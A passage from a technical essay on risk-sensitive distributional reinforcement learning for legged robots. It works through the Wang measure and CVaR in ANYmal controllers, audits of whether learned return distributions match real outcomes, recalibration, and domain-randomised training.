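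The Wang measure then turns each set of predictions into one number. Suppose ANYmal is facing a step. A moment later, it may have its front feet on the step or still be standing in front of it. In this invented example, the critic predicts five equally likely returns for each situation:

- feet on the step: −10, 5, 10, 12, 13
- still standing: 3, 4, 4, 4, 5

The Wang measure gives the worst fraction τ of the returns a total weight of Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β). At β = 1, the worst fifth gets Φ(−0.84 + 1) = 0.563. The worst two fifths together get 0.772, so the second-worst fifth gets 0.772 − 0.563 = 0.209. The other weights are calculated the same way.

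| Setting | Weights, from worst to best return | Feet on the step | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, β = 0 | 0.2 each | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Cautious, β = 1 | 0.563, 0.209, 0.123, 0.072, 0.033 | −2.1 | 3.5 |
| Bold, β = −1 | 0.033, 0.072, 0.123, 0.209, 0.563 | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| CVaR at level 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The neutral and bold settings favour climbing, while the cautious setting and CVaR favour standing still. With only five values, CVaR at level 0.2 or below would give −10 for climbing.

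The reweighted average, V_β, replaces the ordinary value in policy training. For each recorded step, the computer calculates

δ = r + γ V_β(s′) − V_β(s)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. The advantage of an action is a weighted sum of δ over the steps that follow it. Training uses PPO, which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely but limits how far the policy can change at once. If both actions in the example earn the same immediate reward, a neutral robot learns to put its feet on the step and a cautious one learns to stay where it is.

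The result is hard to describe as any standard kind of risk aversion, because the measure distorts only the critic's predictions, while the rewards in the recorded stretch enter the sum at their ordinary weight. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) lists the controller among methods whose policies are optimal for neither whole-course nor step-by-step risk. It bases this on a 2022 result by Lim and Malik, which predates the controller. The robot may still behave sensibly, but it would be false to say that β = 1 minimises the Wang risk of the walk.

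### Two adjustable controllers without a return distribution

Schneider and colleagues first steered a simulated robot along an obstacle course. With a cautious setting, it descended steep stairs safely on every attempt but would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. With a bold setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on most attempts at the stairs and often crashed in the pit. An operator could therefore use the cautious setting on the stairs and switch to the bold one at the barrier.

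They then compared the controller with two versions of PPO that have an adjustable parameter but no return distribution. PPO1 multiplies the reward for following the speed command by a factor between 0 and 2. PPO2 treats the parts of the reward (speed, energy, collisions and so on) as if they were equally likely outcomes and applies the Wang measure to them. PPO2 failed to learn a policy when its parameter was outside ±0.25.

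All the methods responded to their parameters as intended. With bold settings, the robot followed the speed command more closely but more runs ended early, and cautious settings had the opposite effect. The distributional controller earned much higher returns than either baseline. PPO2 did especially badly, and with PPO1 the robot stopped walking at the most cautious setting, which removes the reward for following the speed command.

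This is good evidence that the distributional method is a better way to build an adjustable controller, but Schneider and colleagues trained each method only once for this comparison because they had limited computing power. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between training runs, and the published confidence intervals cover only variation between starting positions. In a separate test with ten training runs per method, the neutral version earned about the same return as ordinary PPO (27.62 against 27.86), so learning a distribution did not noticeably reduce average performance.

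PPO1 predicts no distribution, yet adjusting the risk parameter still changed the robot's caution in the expected direction. The same response from the distributional controller therefore doesn't show that its predicted distribution is correct.

Returns generally rose with caution, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to bold policies pursuing high-reward actions that often fail. That explains why boldness did worse than neutrality, but not why caution did better, since training tries to make the neutral setting best on average. The evaluation differed from training in some ways, such as not discounting rewards, which may explain why caution did better.

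### Forty-five attempts at a step

On the real ANYmal, Schneider and colleagues commanded the robot to walk up steps of 27 cm and 41 cm at 1.2 metres per second. They counted a refusal when the robot did not try, a failure when it tried without getting up, and a success when it got up. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Setting | 27 cm: refusals, failures, successes | 41 cm: refusals, failures, successes |
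|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Bold | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

At the cautious setting, the robot refused to attempt the high step in 85.7% of trials, while at the other two settings it tried every time and failed. If the setting made no difference, a gap as large as six refusals in seven trials against none in seven would occur less than 1% of the time. Refusing was the right decision, because the robot never got up the high step at any setting.

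The results for the low step are less clear. The neutral setting did worse than the cautious one, with one success instead of two and six failures instead of four. Schneider and colleagues call this a slight inconsistency, and with eight trials per setting it could easily be chance. More surprisingly, the bold setting had the fewest failures as well as the most successes. This could also be chance, but a robot that hesitates halfway up a step may be in more danger than one that keeps climbing, so a cautious setting doesn't guarantee fewer failures on every obstacle.

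The paper appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2024, and its revision from May of that year still contains two apparent errors. The text gives eight trials per setting on the 41 cm step and seven on the 27 cm step. These numbers are almost certainly swapped, because the 85.7% reported for the high step is six sevenths, while all the percentages for the low step are multiples of an eighth. The total of 45 trials is correct either way.

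The other error concerns the sign of β. In the formula, as in the worked example, positive values make the robot cautious, but the table of hardware results labels −1.5 as averse and +1.5 as seeking. The robot's observed behaviour matches these labels, so the signs in the table are probably wrong, or the software used the opposite convention. The two conventions are easy to confuse because Dabney and colleagues' version of the Wang measure shifts the sampled positions τ, which makes negative values cautious, while Schneider and colleagues' formula shifts the cumulative weights, which reverses the sign.

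Later work supports the formula. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the same algorithm for a simulated robot with an arm on a mobile base, and treated positive β as cautious throughout. In a difficult grasping test, the cautious settings did better in the worst fifth of runs. Anyone deploying such a controller should still check the sign of β with a harmless obstacle, because an operator who gets it wrong will make the robot take more risks when it should be cautious.

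### How readable the parameter is

β is easy to use but doesn't describe how dangerous a step is. It expresses a preference, and it stays the same whether the robot is facing a kerb or a cliff. The risk information is in the critic's distribution, which the policy doesn't need once training is over. An operator whose robot stops at a step sees only the refusal, without a probability of falling or a reason.

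The strength of the risk preference, β, determines how much weight the worst predicted returns receive. At β = 1.5, half of the weight falls on the worst 6.7%. Those returns also reflect poor speed tracking and energy use, not only falls. If engineers doubled the penalty for collisions and retrained the robot, β = 1.5 could produce quite different behaviour.

A CVaR level would be easier to explain, but CVaR had the largest shortfall in return of the variants Schneider and colleagues tried. They suggest that ignoring part of the distribution made training less stable. Groom and colleagues could not train a CVaR policy for grasping, and their CVaR policy for navigation performed much worse at levels below 0.05. They think such low levels depend on too few predicted values to be reliable.

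Even the Wang measure has a limited range. Schneider and colleagues report that settings beyond ±1.5 gave stable and more extreme behaviour, but Groom and colleagues, who trained between −1 and 1, found that risk-aware behaviour deteriorated at both ends. An operator therefore can't assume that turning the parameter further always strengthens its effect.

None of this requires the critic's estimated distribution to be accurate. Suppose the critic predicts a fall in 20% of attempts at a step when the true rate is 5%. The robot will still refuse the step more often on a cautious setting than on a bold one, so the parameter will seem to work, but anyone who reads the 20% as a probability will overestimate the risk by a factor of four. Schneider and colleagues say that further research is needed on how well the estimated distribution matches the true one. That research requires comparing predicted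 returns with the returns that follow.

Groom and colleagues' design gives another reason for doubt. Their critic does not receive β as an input, so it must make the same prediction for a cautious robot and a bold one in the same situation, even though their likely outcomes differ.

### Switching policies by the spread of returns

The critic can also run on the robot and set the level of caution automatically. In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) built a controller that works this way for Aliengo, a four-legged robot that walked without cameras in their experiments. They trained a neutral policy and a cautious one that maximises CVaR at level 0.5, the average of the worse half of returns. The controller uses the cautious policy when the predicted returns are widely spread.

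The reward includes rare random penalties so that the critic can learn about danger. For instance, when the body rolls sideways by more than 1 radian (57°), a penalty of 100 applies with a probability of one in 10,000. The average penalty is then only 0.01 per step, which hardly affects the mean but lengthens the lower tail. Because the learned tail partly reflects probabilities that the designers chose, it does not give accident rates.

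The cautious policy was much more robust than its competitors in simulation. The next table shows how often the robot landed successfully after walking off a platform, and for what share of the full run it stayed up on flat ground while carrying a rolling ball and being pushed.

| Method | 40 cm drop | 45 cm drop | Time before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 14.4% | 13.9% | 21% |
| PPO with wider domain randomisation | 20.6% | 14.3% | 17% |
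| RMA, which estimates hidden conditions | 43.5% | 21.4% | 22% |
| Cautious policy | 92.7% | 30.5% | 95% |

Its advantage was smaller on rough ground, where it lasted 30% of the run with the ball and pushes, compared with 15–19% for the others. These tests don't include a neutral policy with the same critic and penalties, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from CVaR. Shi and colleagues show the real robot recovering from pushes and missed steps but give no success rates.

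For switching, they measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted returns, because outliers affect it less than they affect the variance. But outliers may be what matters most for safety. If a robot has a 20% chance of a return of −10 and otherwise earns 10, both percentiles are 10 and the range is 0, the same as for a robot that always earns 10. CVaR at level 0.5 would reflect the risk, since it would be 2 for the first robot and 10 for the second.

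In practice, danger often widens the middle of the distribution too. On a simulated race track, the range increased when the robot stepped off a platform or crossed obstacles. Over 10 runs with 50 robots each, the switching controller had higher returns at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles than policies with a fixed CVaR level. A quarter of the runs did worse than the 25th percentile, which Shi and colleagues call the worst case, and those runs are the most likely to include serious falls.

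### Letting rewards choose the risk level

Another approach is to try several policies and keep the one that works best on the current ground. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) does this with a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. The policies are trained to maximise average return while keeping CVaR above a floor that rises during training. Unlike a policy that maximises CVaR alone, they also learn from their best runs.

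They tested five CVaR levels and ordinary PPO in eight simulated conditions that differed from training, and no level was best in all of them. With drifting speed measurements or delayed commands, the most cautious policy (α = 0.05) had nearly twice PPO's average return. The policy with α = 0.25 did best with changed friction, and PPO did best on a slope.

The robot uses a bandit algorithm to choose between policies. The algorithm tries each policy briefly, then repeatedly selects the one with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the policy's average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance shrinks as a policy gets more trials, so the algorithm gradually settles on one. On the real robot, it chose among three policies.

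| Ground | Policy | Success | Reward per second | Share of choices after two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 1.05 | 0% |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 1.31 | 0% |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 1.35 | 100% |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 100% |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
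| Grass | PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

On flat ground and the ramp, the algorithm found the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes, and on the ramp that policy also succeeded most often. On artificial grass with hidden soccer cones, where success meant staying upright and following commands for 80 seconds, the algorithm made the wrong choice for safety. It ruled out the policy that succeeded 85% of the time and split its choices between two that succeeded 60% and 55% of the time, because they received more reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the algorithm does not account for risk and does not favour safer policies with lower rewards.

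The paper reports 15 trials per policy and terrain, but success rates such as 55% and 85% are impossible with 15 trials. All of the rates would be consistent with 20 trials. The algorithm also has to try unsuitable policies to reject them, which is acceptable on a laboratory ramp but not at the edge of a cliff.

Other methods set the level of caution without such trials. In *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots*, Zhang and Corcodel (2025) taught a Go2 to walk on its hind legs. They adjusted the risk preference during training by the coefficient of variation of the predicted returns, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. This ratio depends on the designer's choice of zero point for the returns. For example, returns of 1 and 3 have a ratio of 0.5, but adding 8 to both reduces it to 0.1 without making the robot any safer.

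This kind of spread measures chance, so it can stay low in a situation that the critic has never encountered. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schubert, Eimer and colleagues therefore set the risk level at each step according to how unfamiliar the situation is. To measure this, they train one network to imitate the outputs of a fixed random network, and its errors are large in situations unlike those in training. In simulated walking tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to a factor of seven compared with agents that had a fixed risk level or none. Brunner, Miki and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty in a walking controller's internal state and use it to make the robot more cautious.

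## Testing whether learned return distributions describe real risk

Schneider and colleagues left open whether the return distribution that their walking controller predicts matches the returns that follow. The same question applies to any system that infers risk from such a distribution, including DistDeD, which warns about intensive-care patients. If a network predicts that one action is risky and another is safe, trying both many times should show that difference.

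*Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, 2026) tested whether learned return distributions describe real risk in agents that play small video games. Most of the largest risk differences the networks predicted did not exist.

Researchers had reasons to expect some error in learned return distributions. They mostly judge distributional methods by agents' scores, and an agent can play well with a wrong distribution as long as it ranks the actions correctly. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) showed that quantile learning can settle on a wrong distribution. In its example with two quantiles, the learned distribution puts half of the probability on a return of 20, although the true return is always below 20. With 100 quantiles the fit is very close, so this error alone may not matter much in practice.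 Others have relied on the learned distribution directly. Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019), for instance, use it to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

### A measure of risk trade-offs

The 1-Wasserstein distance (W₁) between two actions' return distributions is the average distance between returns at the same rank, with each action's returns ranked from worst to best. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 and another earns 0.5 − g or 0.5 + g with equal probability. In the worse half, the returns are 0.5 and 0.5 − g, and in the better half they are 0.5 and 0.5 + g. The distance is g in both halves, so W₁ is g.

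Two actions can also be far apart simply because one is better. Prasad therefore subtracts the difference between the means to get the excess Wasserstein gap:

excess gap = W₁(Z₁, Z₂) − |E[Z₁] − E[Z₂]|

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the returns of the two actions. In the example the means are equal, so the excess gap is g.

If the gamble instead pays 0.6 or 0.8, the distances from the sure 0.5 are 0.1 and 0.3. W₁ and the difference in means are then both 0.2, so the excess gap is 0. Even the gamble's worse outcome beats the sure reward, so a cautious agent has no reason to avoid it.

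The excess gap is 0 exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every rank. That action then scores at least as well as the other under every monotone, law-invariant risk measure. A positive gap means each action is better at some ranks, so a cautious controller and a bold one may choose differently. The gap is 5.6 seconds for the warehouse robot's ramp and aisle, which have equal means.

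The excess gap measures only relative risk, so it can be 0 even when a network predicts a 20% chance of falling for both actions and the true chance is 5%. It also doesn't show which action is riskier. If a network swaps its predictions for the gamble and the sure reward, the gap is still correct but decisions based on those predictions will be wrong, so the decisions need a separate test.

### Restarting the game from a saved state

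The games were Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. They include some randomness. For example, 10% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using its new one. Prasad trained 33 agents, five per game with QR-DQN and three per game with each of C51 and IQN.

For each agent, the audit collected 2,000 game states and ranked them by the predicted excess gap between the two actions with the highest predicted means. It then selected 49 states from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. These 14 had some of the largest predicted trade-offs, so someone using the network to look for risk would notice them first.

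The computer had saved copies of the game at each state. For each action, it restarted the game from these copies 2,000 times, made the agent take that action, and then let the agent play as usual until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed. The resulting returns gave an estimate of the true excess gap.

Two tests compare the prediction with this estimate:

- A trade-off is confirmed if the measured gap is larger than chance would produce. To find out what chance produces, the computer repeatedly splits the returns of a single action into two random halves and measures the gap between them. The true gap there is 0.
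- A prediction is refuted if it exceeds the upper end of a 95% interval for the true gap. The computer obtains this interval by repeatedly resampling the measured returns.

A prediction can also be neither confirmed nor refuted, which is common for small gaps.

If 245 states had no real trade-off, a test with a 5% error rate would still wrongly indicate one in about 12 of them. To limit such false findings, Prasad applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep their expected share of all findings to 10% or less. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 × k/245. The k states with the smallest p-values count as findings.

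### Two earlier versions with opposite errors

The first version of Prasad's audit classified all the predicted risk as false. The software copied the game to restart it, and the copy included the random number generator, so every restart used the same random numbers and replayed the same future. The error was noticeable because a game in which objects appear at random had become perfectly predictable. The final version gives each copy a new random seed.

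The second version confirmed about two thirds of the predictions, but these confirmations were noise because it used only 200 restarts per action and a fixed threshold of 0.05. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and W₁ adds up the sizes of the mismatches, so they don't cancel. In one Breakout state with widely varying returns, pairs of 200-return samples from the same distribution had an average excess gap of about 0.07, and 5% of pairs had a gap above 0.22.

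This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 2,000 restarts reduce it by a factor of about 3. The final version also replaces the fixed threshold with one calculated for each state. In the median state, a real trade-off must exceed about 0.07 to be detectable.

Both mistakes could easily occur in other work that restarts a simulator, such as testing a robot's safety filter from saved states.

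### Predicted trade-offs that did not exist

The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs that the audit refuted, first for the top 2% of each agent's ranking and then for the rest.

| Game | QR-DQN | C51 | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 84%, 20% | 81%, 10% | 64%, 7% |
| Seaquest | 84%, 15% | 95%, 16% | 79%, 7% |
| Asterix | 66%, 5% | 57%, 5% | 40%, 8% |

After correction for multiple tests, the audit confirmed no trade-offs in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08. (One heading in the paper says that confidence "anti-correlates" with truth, but these figures show no clear relationship in either direction.)

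The clearest errors were in Breakout, in states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 restarts gave exactly the same return for both actions, but the network predicted two different, spread-out distributions, with an excess gap of up to 0.44. Because the return was no longer random, these errors are clear without a statistical argument. Such states made up 14 of the 70 Breakout states that the audit examined from the top of the QR-DQN rankings.

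The higher refutation rates at the top of the ranking are weaker evidence because large predictions are easier to refute. Prasad therefore shuffled each QR-DQN agent's predictions among its audited states, which kept large predictions in the top group. On average, the audit refuted 81% of the top shuffled predictions and 79% of the top real ones, so the networks were no better than chance at assigning their largest predictions to the right states.

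However, if hardly any state has a real trade-off, no placement can do much better than chance, and the correlation will be close to zero for the same reason. The experiment shows convincingly that the networks predicted trade-offs that weren't there, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would recognise real ones in a riskier game. Prasad acknowledges that the lack of confirmations is partly due to the games.

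The zero result could also have missed up to 12 real trade-offs per game. Each confirmation test used 200 random splits, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.005, unless the software reports a zero. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, at least 13 of 245 states would need that value before any could be confirmed. Before pooling, three individual QR-DQN runs did have confirmed states. Each had exactly three, the smallest number the rule could confirm among 49 states. Prasad released the measured returns, so anyone could repeat the test with more splits.

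### Where the false predictions come from

Poor play does not explain the errors. Across the 33 agents, final score was almost unrelated to the share of top predictions the audit refuted. In Breakout, QR-DQN's score rose from 8.6 after 500,000 training steps to 14.4 after 3 million, while the refuted share stayed between 81% and 88%. The top predicted gaps grew during training in all 15 QR-DQN runs.

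Five agents trained on the same game with different random seeds disagreed about where the risk was. In the states where one agent predicted the largest gaps, the other four typically predicted a gap only 4% as large. Most of the predicted trade-off was therefore specific to one training run, and ranking states by gap size selects the largest errors.

Prasad also tested two pretrained QR-DQN agents on full-size Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout, where the average predicted gap was 0.184 and the measured one was 0.000. In Seaquest, the predicted gaps were so small that the audit could refute only 2 of 14. These agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so they had experienced little of the randomness that the audit introduced. Prasad tried to train full-size agents with this randomness, but they did not reach competitive scores with the computing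 resources available.

The suspected cause is bootstrapping. Like most reinforcement learning methods, C51, QR-DQN and IQN train a network partly on its own predictions for the next state, and the policy those predictions describe keeps changing. How a method represents the distribution seems to matter less, because all three had the problem.

No experiment isolated this cause. Auditing a network trained on complete observed returns would be one way to do so. *RS-Diffuser* (2026), which uses predicted return distributions to choose between plans, already trains its network this way.

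### A corridor with known risks

An audit that never confirms anything may be incapable of doing so. Prasad checked for this problem with RiskyGrid, a ten-step corridor. At each step, the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g with equal probability. The agent can see g, which varies between 0 and 2 along the corridor.

The same audit of three QR-DQN agents confirmed 143 of 147 states, and the other four had g = 0, so there was nothing to confirm. Predicted and measured gaps had a correlation of 0.92. The agents' predicted CVaR identified the safer action at least 99% of the time.

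A second version used much smaller gambles, close to the limit of what the audit can detect.

| g | Confirmed | Average measured gap | Average predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The audit can therefore detect real trade-offs, even small ones. The networks ranked these trade-offs well (correlation 0.89) but predicted less than half their true size. These agents also trained by bootstrapping, so bootstrapping alone does not always make the learned distribution inaccurate.

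The corridor is much easier than most control problems because the size of each gamble is visible and the result is immediate. A robot's mistake, by contrast, may lead to a fall several seconds later. A harder test, with delayed risks of known size, would show whether the networks fail only where there is little risk to learn or also where the risk is hard to trace to an earlier action.

### When the advice led to safer choices

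The next test used CVaR to compare decisions. From the states with the largest predicted trade-offs, Prasad kept those where the measured CVaR clearly differed between the two actions. The table shows how often choosing by each agent's predicted CVaR at α = 0.1 gave the truly safer action, followed by the result of choosing the action with the higher predicted mean.

| Game | QR-DQN | C51 | IQN |
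|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81%, 44% | 65%, 71% | 79%, 42% |
| Seaquest | 34%, 63% | 28%, 56% | 51%, 49% |
| Asterix | 52%, 48% | 36%, 57% | 47%, 73% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN and IQN gave useful recommendations. The true CVaR of QR-DQN's choices averaged only 0.20 below the best available, compared with 1.36 below when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, QR-DQN's recommendations were worse than chance, with an average shortfall of 0.65, compared with 0.30 when choosing by the mean. C51's recommendations were worse than choosing by the mean in all three games.

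The QR-DQN and C51 results are each based on 14 to 35 states, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The Seaquest result for QR-DQN is more reliable, because at α = 0.25 it was even further below 50% (p = 0.0008). Prasad found no rule for deciding in advance whether to trust the advice in a new game.

The audit found hardly any real trade-offs, so the safer action was probably also better on average in most of these states. A network with accurate means would then have chosen the safer action nearly every time without a risk estimate. Choosing by the predicted mean succeeded only 42–73% of the time, so the means were probably unreliable in these states too. Some of CVaR's benefit in Breakout may come from happening to correct a wrong mean.

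### Ensembles and training for caution

Prasad tried several repairs, first training QR-DQN agents to maximise CVaR at level 0.25 instead of the mean. The audit refuted 88–98% of these agents' top predictions and confirmed none. Training an agent to act on the lower tail of its predictions therefore does not necessarily make that tail accurate.

The second was an ensemble of five networks with averaged quantiles. Averaging should help if the networks make different errors, and it helped somewhat.

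| Game | One network: top predictions refuted | Ensemble: top predictions refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 95% | 81% |
| Seaquest | 100% | 98% |
| Asterix | 95% | 57% |

The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs for the ensemble in Breakout, but none in the other games. The correlation with the measured gaps remained low, between −0.11 and 0.14. The five networks shared their training data, so they may have made some of the same errors.

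A third experiment trained the networks further on measured returns from some of the audited states. This roughly halved the error in the predicted distributions on other states, but the share of refuted trade-offs there rose from 25% to 33%. A trade-off is a small difference between two predictions, so both predictions can improve while the difference stays wrong. About 24 training states per agent may also have been too few.

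### Calibrated but useless

The last repair was recalibration, which adjusts predictions to match outcomes. Prasad fitted a non-decreasing curve from predicted to measured gaps on some of the audited states and tested it on others.

The adjustment worked well in the corridor, where the adjusted predictions still identified 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In the MinAtar games, the share of refuted top predictions fell from 65–82% to 11–37%, but only because the curve shrank the predictions to 12–22% of their original size. The adjusted predictions no longer identified any real trade-offs in these games.

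A calibrated risk figure can still be useless for deciding when to avoid the warehouse ramp. Suppose the robot slips on 9% of trips when the ramp is wet and 1% when it is dry, and the two conditions are equally common. A controller that always reports a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of its trips end in a slip, but it gives the same figure for wet and dry trips. Although a controller that reports 4% when wet and 0.4% when dry is badly calibrated, its figures show which trips are more dangerous. Recalibration can correct the second controller by scaling its figures up, but it can't make the first distinguish wet from dry.

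*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes an example model that draws the width of each predicted distribution at random, regardless of the input. With a suitable distribution, exactly 10% of outcomes still fall below the predicted 10% quantile, and the same holds for every other percentage. The model therefore passes a standard calibration test.

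Levi and colleagues propose grouping predictions with similar stated uncertainty and comparing each group's actual error with the stated one. This test detects when stated uncertainties are random, but a model would still pass if it gave every prediction the same uncertainty and that value matched its average error. They therefore also report how much the stated uncertainty varies between cases.

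Prasad probably goes too far in concluding from the recalibration that the MinAtar networks are uninformative about risk, rather than just wrong about its size. If the games contain almost no real trade-offs, an adjusted prediction close to zero is correct, and the networks had little information about risk to learn. The corridor agents show that the same type of network can learn such information when it is present.

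### Conformal and evidential methods

Several methods are meant to make return distributions more reliable, but they test something different from what the audit measures. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, which the robot-arm safety filters used to set their thresholds. They train a quantile network, then measure how far returns in separate data differ from the predicted mean, and make the interval wide enough to cover 90% of these errors. Because complete returns are often unavailable, they add up a few observed rewards and fill in the rest from the learned distribution.

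In two simulated problems, the network's own 90% intervals contained the true return too rarely, while the conformal intervals contained it close to 90% of the time. This supports Prasad's finding that the raw distributions are unreliable. But the conformal interval in these experiments is the predicted mean plus or minus the same amount in every state, so it can be correct on average without showing which states are risky, like the controller that always reports 5%. Gan and colleagues note that their method also works with other error scores, some of which let the width vary.

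*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) combines QR-DQN with evidential learning, in which one network also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. The resulting agents learned faster and scored higher on most of five MinAtar games than agents trained with an earlier method that separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Higher scores don't show that the risk estimates are right, and the calibration step compares the predicted quantiles with the network's own bootstrapped targets, not with returns from completed games. Stutts and colleagues also switched off the games' random repetition of actions, partly because it interfered with calibration. Prasad audited neither this method nor the conformal one.

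### Simulated robots and rare events

The closest independent check used simulated robots on four walking and running tasks. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) compared predicted return distributions with returns measured after training. Its error score ignores errors in the mean and divides the remaining error by the true spread of returns. Lower scores are better, and a network that predicted a single value with no spread would score 1.

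| Task | IQN | New method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 10.36 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.59 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, predicting no spread would have been far more accurate than IQN's distribution. The new method learns a smooth density instead of a fixed set of quantiles or sample returns. It was more accurate than IQN on all four tasks, but on Hopper it was still less accurate than predicting no spread. These results concern the whole distribution, so they don't show how often a network misjudges which of two actions is riskier.

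The same study shows the opposite error, in which a network misses a real danger. In a small test problem, a risky action led to a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5%. This is too rare for methods that represent the distribution by 128 equally likely returns, a weakness they share with QR-DQN's quantiles. Their estimates of the probability were wrong by a factor of more than 100, compared with about 1.2 for the new method. Haußmann and Kandemir point out that their density works poorly when returns take only a few exact values, as they often do when the only outcomes are a fall or no fall. In those cases their method reverts to sample returns.

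### The precedent of saliency maps

Game researchers had already had to lower their expectations of another readable output, the saliency map, which colours the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence, only three of which had support from further experiments.

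Atrey and colleagues tested some typical explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the saliency map often highlights a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing that score made the agent play worse, sometimes much worse, while the map stayed nearly the same. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them.

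It is clearer how to test a return distribution than an interpretation of a saliency map. A claim such as "the agent is aiming at the gap" is hard to test until somebody defines aiming. A predicted 20% chance of losing the ball can be tested by counting how often the ball is lost when the agent makes that prediction, although collecting enough outcomes is difficult.

### Auditing robots and medical policies

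Prasad's audit needed thousands of restarts from the same state, which takes little computation for a small game. Training and auditing the MinAtar and corridor agents cost less than $9 in computing time. A robotics team could run a similar audit in its training simulator, although the results would only be as realistic as the simulator. The team would also have to adapt the comparison for ANYmal's controller, because that controller's critic predicts returns for situations, not individual actions.

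Testing on a real robot severely limits the number of trials. With 20 trials per action instead of 2,000, the sampling noise would be about ten times as large, and most trade-offs of the size predicted in MinAtar would be undetectable. Engineers could concentrate on a few situations where the predicted risk would change the decision, and test larger differences, such as a step where the robot is predicted to fall half the time.

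A hospital observes each patient under only one course of treatment, so the ideal way to check a predicted difference in risk between two treatments is a randomised trial.

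## Robust training without an explicit risk estimate

If learned risk estimates can be as wrong as those in Prasad's audit, a team may prefer to leave them out and focus on training a policy that rarely fails. The best evidence for this approach comes from walking robots. In the Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, a controller trained this way guided four ANYmal robots through tunnels and caves without a fall. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the robots' team won the final on 23 September 2021.

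### Random conditions and worst conditions

Domain randomisation trains a policy in a simulator whose physics, noise and disturbances change at random from run to run. Adversarial training searches for the disturbances that harm the policy most and trains on those. If J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π under conditions m, the two aims are:

- domain randomisation: maximise the average of J(π, m) over randomly drawn m
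- adversarial training: maximise the lowest J(π, m) over all allowed m

Suppose policy A earns 10 in nine simulators and −20 in a tenth, while policy B earns 6 in all ten. Domain randomisation favours A because its average is higher, at 7. Adversarial training favours B because its worst result is 6, compared with −20 for A. Neither method gives the operator a numerical estimate of risk.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* how they trained the competition controller. They varied the masses of the robot's body and legs and its starting posture and speed, pushed the body with random forces, and occasionally made the ground slippery. A "teacher" policy first learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the pushes. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher using only the readings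 available to a real robot, including a map of ground heights with deliberate errors. The map had the errors of normal operation in 60% of runs, large offsets in 30%, and so much noise in the other 10% that it contained almost no information.

This approach avoids much of the work of modelling uncertainty. Snow, tall grass and reflective floors affect the robot's sensors in different ways, but all produce wrong heights, so the designers did not have to model each one or estimate how often it occurs. They still had to choose the size of the errors and the 60/30/10 split.

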